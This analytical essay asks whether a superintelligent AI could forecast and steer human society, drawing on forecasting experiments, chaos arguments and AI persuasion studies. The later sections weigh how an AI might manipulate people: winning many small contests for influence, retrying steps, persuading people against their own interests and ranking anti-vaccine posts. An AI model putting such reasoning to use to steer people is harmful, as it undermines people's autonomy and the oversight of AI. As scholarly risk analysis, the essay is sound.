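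Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the informal version of Popper's argument gets its conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. It doesn't follow that such knowledge will exist, or that we can't predict much of what people will later accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it is impossible to know an answer you don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably go on changing history, but as a good guess from experience, not a matter of logic. Some people predicted television long before they knew how to build one, so a forecaster may be able to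 foresee the outline of a discovery.

Even if the formal proof is sound, it gives little support to the unpredictability claim, because it concerns what a predictor can know about *its own* future results. A superintelligence might already know what human scientists will discover in ten years, much as a chess teacher can often guess what a pupil will work out next month. It would have more trouble predicting a future that depended on its own discoveries. The proof also applies to both humans and machines, so it doesn't show that humans are close to the limit of what can be predicted. Popper said that the argument doesn't rule out many social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. He said it rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them.

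### The charge against the claim

Critics can accuse supporters of the unpredictability claim of interpreting every result so that it never counts against their view. On this account, supporters treat the failures of today's predictors as proof of a permanent limit, and say that anything predicted successfully was always predictable. If an AI fails to foresee a revolution, they conclude that revolutions are unpredictable, but if it forecasts an election correctly, they conclude that the election was easy to predict.

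*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) presents a scholarly version of the complaint about failures. Yan and Rahal argue that any claim about how predictable something is depends on a particular set of information. Prediction errors can come from a poor model, bad measurement of the outcome, missing or badly measured facts about the people involved, or genuine randomness. Because researchers cannot tell when they have removed all the error that better methods would remove, Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know how close current predictions are to the limit.

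One failure cannot locate the limit, but a pattern of failures can be informative. If researchers keep adding data and improving their models and the error stops falling, a nearby limit becomes more probable, because someone who thought there was plenty left to learn would have expected more progress. The opposite view, that society could be predicted with the right information, can also become unfalsifiable. Yan and Rahal say that life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future, though they accept that the random part of the error may be large. If every failure is taken to show only that we have not yet found the right information, no failure can count against that possibility. Similarly, years of unsuccessful research cannot refute Watkins's statement that a cure for a disease exists.

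The complaint about reclassified successes is also only partly fair, because some social outcomes are easier to forecast than others. Martin and colleagues point out that predicting a film's box-office revenue a few days ahead is very different from predicting the next blockbuster months ahead. They call it misleading to cite success on easy cases as evidence that harder ones are equally predictable. Popper's rule about new assumptions applies here too, so supporters of the claim should list the hard questions before they see the results.

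### The lowest possible Brier score

Supporters of the claim can answer both complaints by naming a number in advance. The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that an event has a true probability p and that a forecaster states a probability q. The score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The expected score is therefore:

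p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast. Across many events, no forecaster's expected Brier score can be lower than the average of p(1 − p). If every event has a 10% chance of happening, this minimum is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a forecaster who says 20% every time would expect to score 0.10. For fair coin tosses, the minimum is 0.25.

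A forecaster can still beat the floor by luck. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, and a forecaster gives each one 10%. The forecaster will score 0.05 if only five happen, and there is about a 6% chance that five or fewer will. With 10,000 events, a score that low would be practically impossible. So if a supporter of the unpredictability claim names a floor of 0.09 for a certain kind of question, that claim can be tested. It would be refuted if a forecaster scored far below 0.09 on thousands of such questions and other researchers could reproduce the result.

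The floor depends on what information the forecaster is allowed. Take 1,000 events that all look 10% likely. Suppose that new information reveals that 100 of them are 55% likely and the other 900 are 5% likely. The average probability is still 10%, but the floor is now:

(0.1 × 0.55 × 0.45) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0675

The new information has removed a quarter of the error that was unavoidable without it. If the world were deterministic and a forecaster knew everything about it, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the unavoidable error would be zero. To the extent that a die throw obeys deterministic laws, someone who could measure it precisely enough could in principle predict the result.

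Saying that "elections are 30% unpredictable" means very little until someone specifies what the forecaster may know and how far ahead they are forecasting. Strictly, irreducible error is the error that remains when the forecaster has all *obtainable* information, and people can reasonably disagree about what an AI could obtain. An AI that has read every minister's private messages has a lower minimum error than one that reads only the newspapers, and the claim that society is irreducibly unpredictable covers both.

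However, the claim's supporters only need to show that the floor is close to what skilled humans already achieve, which doesn't require knowing its exact value. If the best human teams score 0.15 on some set of questions, an AI could lower that score by at most 0.01 if the floor is 0.14, but by up to 0.10 if the floor is 0.05.

### Running the same market eight times

It is difficult to measure how much of society's unpredictability is irreducible because history happens only once. If an unknown singer becomes famous, nobody can rerun history to see how often that would have happened. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by building a small market that they could run several times.

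The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some chose without seeing what anyone else had done. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they could see how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, but not what was happening in other worlds. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

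The researchers ran two versions of this experiment. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts were easy to overlook. In the other, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which strengthened the influence of earlier choices.

The researchers measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. For example, a song with 2%, 3% and 7% of the downloads in three worlds would have differences of 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, an average of about 3.3. They compared the results with the differences between random groups of people who had chosen independently.

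Songs' success varied more between the worlds than between the independent groups, and the variation was larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Popular songs also became more popular, and unpopular ones less so. Quality still mattered, because the songs that people liked most when they chose independently never did very badly and those they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

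The variation between the eight worlds is unusually direct evidence of a limit on prediction. A forecaster who knew everything the worlds had in common, and nothing else, could do no better than predict each song's average share across them. The variation around that average sets a minimum error for anyone with that information, however intelligent. Salganik and colleagues went further and concluded that such markets have inherent limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has".

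That is too strong. The groups in the eight worlds were statistically alike, but they were made up of different people, who arrived in a different order. Someone who knew each participant's tastes and place in the queue could probably have made better forecasts, though no record company has that information. A forecaster could also wait for the first few hundred downloads, since early success tends to produce more success. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and say it generally works much better than forecasting from information available before the process began.

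The experiment also did not measure how close human experts were to the limit of predictability. Someone who thinks an AI could forecast hits much better than record executives would still expect some variation between the worlds. The result is good evidence against perfect predictability, which hardly anyone in this dispute defends, but only weak evidence that humans are already near the limit.

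A 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reported that distorting information about songs' popularity weakened the link between their appeal and how popular they became, and reduced total downloads. Someone who controls what people see of each other's choices can therefore influence a market, with some loss of overall activity, even if its natural course is hard to forecast.

Outside an experiment, researchers usually have to infer the limit of predictability from how well their best models perform. They often measure performance with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. Predicting the average every time gives an R² of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. If success depends partly on the quality of a song or message and partly on luck, someone who knows only its quality can achieve an R² of at most 1 minus the share of the variation that remains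 among items of equal quality.

Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. They had an exceptional amount of data, including how the same content had performed before, but their best model still explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated posts spreading through a similar network. Predictions could be much more accurate there, but only if the posts were of similar quality and the forecaster knew their quality perfectly. Small errors in that knowledge considerably lowered the highest possible accuracy.

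The simulation supports the unpredictability claim better than the model's failure does, because it gives a reason why greater intelligence might not help much. If real networks behave the same way, even a superintelligence would need nearly perfect information to reach the higher limit. But this result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how posts spread, which may be wrong.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

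The best-known test of how well researchers can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020. It used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams the data collected up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers kept back some children's outcomes, and the teams could check their models only against those.

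In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) report that the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best model of grades achieved an R² of 0.19. Its root mean squared error was therefore only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

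A low Brier score could be misleading for the yes-or-no outcomes. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, about 6% of the families in the training data experienced eviction and about 21% a layoff. Predicting these base rates for every family would give an expected Brier score of about 0.056 for eviction and 0.166 for layoffs. The eviction score would be lower only because evictions were rarer. Anyone who proposes a floor for prediction error therefore also has to specify the questions, and it helps to compare each score with the score from the base rate alone.

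The Challenge was a good test of what researchers could do in 2020 with that survey, and many people took it as evidence that lives are inherently unpredictable. Lundberg and colleagues later investigated where the errors came from. They divided the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = variation among people who look identical in the data + error in estimating the average outcome of such people

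Variation among apparently identical people is called "irreducible error" because no method can remove it without changing the task. But it is irreducible only for a given set of data, since better data could reveal differences between people who used to look identical. The other part of the error, called "learning error," could shrink if researchers had more cases or a better method.

To find out what the data had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, apparently helped by an elderly neighbour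 who got her ready for school and by grandparents who took her in. The survey had not asked about that kind of support. Another girl had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but their relationship was much worse than that answer conveyed.

These cases have different implications for the unpredictability claim. A better survey could have recorded Lola's neighbour and the other girl's home life. But Charles moved to the basement years after data collection ended, and it is hard to see how anyone could have foreseen that when he was nine. A forecaster who could update the forecast monthly would have had a much easier task. One weakness of the interviews is that almost any life contains events that seem to explain its outcome afterwards. The researchers tried to limit this by having someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview,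 but the interviews still cannot show how much of the error each cause produced.

More data might not solve the problem. Information about more children would reduce the learning error but would not reveal the differences between apparently identical children. More information about each child would reveal some of those differences, but a model would then have more to learn from the same number of cases. Even if experts cut the 12,942 features down to 1,000, a simple model with one term for each feature and one for each pair would have 500,500 terms to estimate. An AI that already understood people well might need far fewer cases, because it could identify the terms that mattered. Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that human experts have such knowledge and were unsure whether anyone ever will.

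They expect low predictability to be normal for surveys of this kind, but they say that one task cannot settle how predictable lives are in general and that other researchers should test their expectation. So they do not treat every failure as proof of a permanent limit. Yan and Rahal still object to calling the outcomes unpredictable, because they think the outcomes were only difficult to predict from the information that researchers could measure at the time.

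Later work supports that objection. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a British study of people born in a single week of 1958. At age 11, the children had written short essays imagining their lives at 25, and their teachers had assessed their abilities and behaviour. Wolfram used a language model to convert the essays into numbers. The essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data together explained 38% of the variation in the education people had reached by age 33. A model that used only family background, similar to the baseline in the Fragile Families Challenge, explained 18% or 19% in the British data.

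Anyone who had taken 19% as the permanent limit for predicting educational success from childhood data would have been wrong within a few years. The comparison isn't exact, because school grades at 15 are not the same as education reached by 33, and the British children were a more homogeneous group. The American data also included test scores and a survey of teachers, so the essays were not the only difference. But the comparison between 19% and 38% within the British study avoids most of these problems, and it shows how much the apparent limit can depend on the information available.

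Teachers' assessments, the essays and the genetic data together explained 38% of the variation, but this doesn't show that the remaining 62% is predictable. Separately, they explained 29%, 26% and 19%, so much of the information overlapped. Replacing the language model's numerical summary of the essays with one from a newer model made little difference. This suggests that better reading of the same essays would not help much, although nobody has tried with anything close to a superintelligence. Some traits also stayed hard to predict, such as motivation at school, where the essays explained only 8% of the variation.

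The Challenge and the British study were both about individuals, and a society can be predictable even if its members are not. Suppose that each of 10,000 children independently has a 20% chance of leaving school early. Nobody can say which children will leave, but about 95% of the time the total will be between 1,920 and 2,080. The music experiment shows that when people copy each other, their choices are no longer independent, and small early differences can grow instead of averaging out. Evidence about individual lives is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI could forecast an election or a war.

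### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The most testable version of the unpredictability claim is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people against their own interests. The prediction first appeared in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In that version, the humans can also use simple automated tools.

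Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines dominate humans in tasks such as chess because speed matters in them, and that speed matters in few important real-world tasks. When a job does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the remaining error in forecasting and persuasion to the randomness of events, which speed cannot reduce.

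*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that speed was not the obstacle in predicting the shapes of proteins. By its account, human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the apparent limit was only a limit of human methods. The essay concludes that those with lesser understanding cannot tell how random the world is. The example is a good reason not to infer a limit from a plateau, but it is weak evidence about elections, because voters, unlike proteins, read forecasts and copy each other. We also have some idea of how random the world is, since experiments such as the music market can measure the randomness that remains with a given set of information.

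The argument from randomness is also stronger for forecasting than for persuasion. Suppose one message persuades 10% of people to comply and a better one persuades 90%. The lowest expected squared error in forecasting whether a particular person will comply is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both cases. Individual responses are equally hard to forecast, but the second message is nine times as effective. Randomness in how people respond therefore doesn't show that human persuaders are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate reason to think they are, such as people's resistance to acting against their interests.

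They concede that "some care is necessary" to make their predictions precise. It isn't clear how much allowance to make for well-known but minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. If forecasters are well calibrated, 80% of the events they call 80% likely happen. If only 70% happen, their overconfidence adds a penalty of (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 to their average Brier score on those forecasts. An AI could remove this penalty by correcting the overconfidence, without knowing any more about politics than the humans do. Someone has to decide beforehand whether that would count as meaningfully outperforming them.

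The self-interest condition needs a definition too. Narayanan and Kapoor included it because many tests of AI persuasion ask people only to change an opinion or give up a small sum, which reveals little about whether an AI could get them to do something dangerous. Unless the condition sets a minimum sacrifice, a defender could dismiss any successful test by saying that people gave up too little.

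A more serious problem is who the AI has to beat. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI can usefully be called more intelligent than people assisted by AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. A team that can copy the AI's answers can always match its score. The paper draws a comparison with chess. Former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computers playing alone. By about 2013, according to the paper, the human had nothing left to contribute. Such a team might still draw with the computer by playing every move it recommended, but that would not show that the human was good at chess.

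The objection is right about the general statement, but it doesn't apply to the forecasting prediction as written. In that prediction, the AI competes against trained humans with *simple* automated tools, most naturally read as things like spreadsheets and programs that average several people's forecasts. The prediction would become unfalsifiable only if its defenders later expanded "simple automated tools" to include the AI itself. They can prevent this by listing the permitted tools before the contest.

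In a sharper version of the test, a neutral organisation could choose 500 geopolitical questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A team of superforecasters and an AI answer them at the same time using the same public information, and the team may not use language models. Supporters of the prediction say the AI's average Brier score will be no more than 0.01 below the team's. Suppose the AI then scores 0.12 and the team 0.15, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the questions are independent, the average gap of 0.03 would be about 4.5 times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be luck. With 100 questions, the gap would be only twice its standard error, which is much less convincing.

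Such a result would refute the sharper prediction, and equally clear results on other sets of questions would make it hard to blame the choice of questions. It would not necessarily refute the broader unpredictability claim, because a gap of 0.03 may not count as "much better". A draw would be harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has no end date, so a draw would be consistent with it, but a better AI could still refute it the following year. A draw would be stronger evidence of a permanent limit if several generations of AI had improved at other tasks but not at this one.

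## Whether steering a society requires predicting it

One argument against the manipulation claim is that nobody can manipulate a society without forecasting it far ahead, because manipulators need to know what their actions will lead to. If this is right, strong evidence that societies are unpredictable is also strong evidence against the claim. The most developed argument that manipulation requires prediction uses chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

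In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits prediction in ways no amount of intelligence can overcome. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Heninger and Johnson think that some human behaviour is probably just as unpredictable in principle, and that this might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, especially to gain precise, long-term control over them.

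### The pinball calculation

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyzes a simple game with three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the distance L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player launches a ball and wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit its surface at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, they are further apart:

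gap after a bounce ≥ (2L / R) × gap before it = 5 × gap before it

After N bounces, the gap has therefore grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position much more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that not even a superintelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

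Better measurement helps little. If each bounce multiplies the error by five, making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the prediction by only about four bounces, since 5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125.

But even a low limit on prediction can be far above human performance. If someone could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would reach 2 cm after about three bounces. A superintelligence with perfect equipment could predict about 12 bounces, four times as many.

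It is also unclear how much of social life resembles the three disks. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports clear evidence of chaos in traffic and weaker evidence in financial markets, but states that it was written with little expertise about societies. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in politics, so no figure comparable to the 12 bounces exists there.

### Control without long-range prediction

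Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, avoiding the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill, since players have to work around it. Critics draw the opposite conclusion, because a limit of 12 bounces between the disks does not cap the score of a player who keeps the ball away from them. One critic says that the best players can keep a ball in play for days and stop only when they get tired.

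A manipulator could similarly avoid plans that depend on how a crowd will react to a rumour, and rely instead on more predictable behaviour, such as officials following their procedures.

Frequent corrections can also control a system whose distant future is unknown. Suppose the ball starts 1 mm off its intended path and the error grows fivefold with each bounce, reaching 25 mm after two. If a device measures the ball after every bounce and nudges it back to within 1 mm of the path, the error never exceeds 5 mm, even after ten thousand bounces. The device never has to predict more than one bounce ahead. Engineers use fast corrections of this kind to confine the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Some systems can be controlled without any forecast. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

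AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. The controller would have to counteract the kinds of disturbance that chaos amplifies before the errors grew too large. If the brain amplifies atomic noise until it affects behaviour, the controller would have to make atomic-scale corrections inside the brain more than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a human brain.

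This counts against arbitrary behavioural control, the top level of the persuasion ladder. Most manipulation requires much less prediction. Nobody can predict exactly what an employee will say tomorrow, but a salary reliably gets them to come to work.

Another objection is that if unpredictability ruled out steering a society, it would also rule out things humans already do. Humans plan cities and win wars despite facing the same chaos with worse instruments and less computing power than a superintelligence would have. Someone who uses chaos to argue that a superintelligence could not do much better than humans needs the further premise that humans have already exploited nearly all the regularity in society, which may be true but doesn't follow from chaos theory.

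A manipulator also doesn't need to control events perfectly if it only has to do better than its rivals. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests for influence, such as votes on local committees. Each contest is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the AI has about a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of them.

However, if the AI needs to win ten contests in a row, with the same 55% chance in each, its chance of success is only 0.25%. If it can try each step up to three times, the chance rises to about 38%. A small advantage therefore helps an agent much more when it can spread its efforts or try again than when it has to get a long sequence of steps right the first time.

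### Where societies differ from pinball

The replies about control rely on conditions that societies often don't meet, such as quick feedback. A pinball player sees where the ball is going almost immediately, while a government may wait years to find out whether a reform worked. If the error in a plan doubles every month, someone who can correct it monthly never faces more than a doubling, but if the information arrives six months late, the error will have grown 64-fold. An AI could shorten some delays by reading messages and talking to people every day, but it would still have to wait for the results of an election or a harvest.

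Unlike pinball disks, people can also resist. If they discover that someone is manipulating them, they may stop listening, warn others or set a trap. Even without an organised opponent, a method can stop working because it has become known. AI Impacts makes a similar point about financial markets, where a pattern that anyone can profit from tends to disappear once traders find it.

Manipulators may also get very few attempts. A player who loses the ball can start another game, but plotters whose coup fails usually go to prison. The calculation with three tries per step therefore applies only if a failed attempt leaves the AI free to try again and doesn't make people more suspicious of it.

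These differences mean that steering will be easier in some parts of society than in others, but they don't restore the original argument. An AI that sells products to millions of people gets fast feedback and many retries, while one that tries to start a revolution gets neither. It may still be able to choose a different route to the same goal, however. One critic of the pinball argument gives the example of a government that can't predict or divert hurricanes but can still reduce the damage by changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people live on the coast.

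### Turning a music chart upside down

In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, songs did better in some copies of the same market than in others, which showed how hard popularity is to forecast. Two of the researchers, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, then tested whether they could change it. For *Leading the Herd Astray*, they recruited 12,207 people for a similar online market. They let a genuine ranking develop and then inverted it, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. New participants saw the false download counts, and their own downloads added to those counts. For comparison, other participants saw the true counts or none at all.

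For most songs, false popularity became real over time, a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the false ranking didn't hold across the whole market, partly because the best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how such a recovery could happen. Even if many people choose whatever is most popular, enough others may choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too.

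Salganik and Watts changed the popularity of most of the songs in their study without having to forecast which would become hits. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, reports an experiment showing that social influence does not have to make a market unpredictable. The market's designer may therefore be able to make it easier to predict as well as to steer.

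The music experiment is only weak evidence for the manipulation claim. The researchers controlled the only chart, nobody was trying to counter their influence, and the participants had little reason to care which song they downloaded. Even so, the manipulation failed on the songs with the strongest appeal. Someone who believes in superhuman steering and someone who thinks steering works only on trivial choices would both have expected roughly this result.

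### The branch nobody sees

It is harder to test whether someone can steer a society than whether they can forecast what it will do. We can check a forecast by waiting to see whether it comes true. To judge whether an intervention worked, we also have to know what would have happened without it, which we can't observe.

Claims about steering a society are easy to protect from evidence. If an AI backs a candidate who wins, a sceptic can say the candidate would have won anyway. If the candidate loses, a believer can say the defeat would have been worse without the AI's help. Either might be right, but the result of one election isn't enough to tell.

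In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes conditional forecasting as one of the main challenges left in AI forecasting. A conditional forecast says how likely an outcome is if something else happens, and choosing between policies requires this kind of forecast. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on traditional ones. Experts there told Alexander that they expected AIs to improve gradually at conditional questions, but that AIs were probably still worse at them than top superforecasters.

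Even an accurate conditional forecast may be a bad basis for a decision. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the American economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes simply because a bad economy helped them win and then continued.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be bad or good before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of being bad a year later, and a good economy has a 20% chance of turning bad. Then:

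P(bad later | opposition wins) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

P(bad later | government wins) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

Both forecasts are correct, but the election has no effect on the economy, so campaigning for the government would not prevent a recession.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, distinguish the two questions with standard notation. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in the cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. An agent needs the second to steer. An AI could try to calculate it from many conditional forecasts that hold other factors fixed, such as the state of the economy before the vote. According to Alexander, ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 branches, which is far too many for a human forecaster but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, but no study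 has measured how well it works.

### Replaying simulated histories

Lee and colleagues can observe the counterfactual because they use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They save a game, change one thing, and run it both with and without the change. Forecasters read a report on the world at turn 60 and predict what will happen later in one version or the other.

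In pilot tests, the researchers switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. Telling nine language models about the change moved their forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered world, but the forecasts were still not always accurate. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 on those about the new republic. The second score is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

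Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with the same game and eleven more recent models. They made changes such as adding money to a treasury or altering a civilisation's attitude to its neighbours. They also made placebo changes, which should have had almost no effect. One of their measures compares each predicted effect with the real one:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

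A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the error is 150 and the score is −0.5.

Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 on the size of the effects in the main setting, which is worse than if they had predicted no effect. They also shifted their forecasts as much after the placebo changes as after the real ones. Randomness can't explain all of this, because a model with a manual of the game's regularities and some software tools scored +0.13, against an estimated ceiling of +0.39.

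In the game Freeciv, the models that were best at ordinary forecasting were not reliably the best at predicting the effects of interventions. An AI that beats superforecasters on questions about elections may therefore still be poor at choosing how to influence one, and an AI with mediocre forecasts might be a good judge of what a particular action will do. This makes forecasting records weaker evidence of whether an AI can steer a society. However, Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules and cannot learn that someone is manipulating them, so skill in the game may not transfer to people who adapt.

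### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised experiments give a partial view of counterfactuals in the real world. Researchers divide people into groups at random, intervene in one group, and use the other to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. A forecast of the difference between the groups is a causal forecast that researchers can score.

Humans are moderately good at predicting the results of social science research. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite informative about the real effect, but people tended to overestimate its size. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, although expertise in the relevant field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

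Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested an old model, GPT-4, on 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked the model to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, then compared the simulated groups to get predicted effects. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlations stayed high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. The correlations were lower for 15 very large studies that each tested many interventions, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

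GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. This matters less for manipulation, because a manipulator who wants the most effective message needs only the ranking, which is still correct if a model doubles every effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a harmful use of this kind, asking whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose among existing ones.

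The newest evidence covers the size of effects as well as their order. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after their training data ended. The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers, but the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly on only 862 of them, from 21 papers.

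Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15. Small errors are less impressive if the effects are also small, so Vivalt compared the forecasts with simple guesses. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. After a correction for chance variation in the studies themselves, where the data allowed it, the error was 0.0145 for Astra and 0.038 for predicting no effect.

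The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges given as 80% likely to contain the real result did contain it 75% to 83% of the time. Predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people's responses to interventions are mostly unpredictable. They are weaker evidence on whether AI is superhuman at predicting those responses, because Vivalt didn't ask human experts the same questions. They are also consistent with a limit on accuracy not far above current performance. On the same 21 papers, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean squared error of 0.023, only slightly worse than Astra's. But a few papers accounted for much of the error, so the sample is too small to show that progress has stalled.

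The questions may also have been easier than average. Vivalt began with 14,103 possible questions but could match and use only about a tenth of them, and studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Success on these questions also doesn't guarantee that a large language model (LLM) simulates people realistically in other ways. Nor does realism in other ways guarantee success on these questions, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) suggests.

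The main limitation of economists' experiments as evidence about steering is that they measure average effects on many people, who usually have no reason to resist. An AI trying to influence such a group often doesn't need good forecasts, because it can run the experiment itself. Suppose one message persuades 10% of people and another persuades 12%. A test with about 3,800 people per message would usually detect the difference, and an AI that talks to millions could run it in a day. Prediction matters most when no such test is possible, for example when an AI has one chance to persuade a particular head of state. No control group can show what that person would otherwise have done, so skill at forecasting average effects is only indirect evidence of what an AI could achieve in such cases.

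## What persuasion experiments can and cannot show

Experiments on AI persuasion avoid the main problem with studying steering, because they have a randomly chosen comparison group. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, have an AI or a human argue with some of them, and then ask everyone again.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with the most persuasive people the researchers could recruit. Its four studies included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

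### AI against champion debaters

In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as returning the Parthenon Marbles to Greece or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the policy by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

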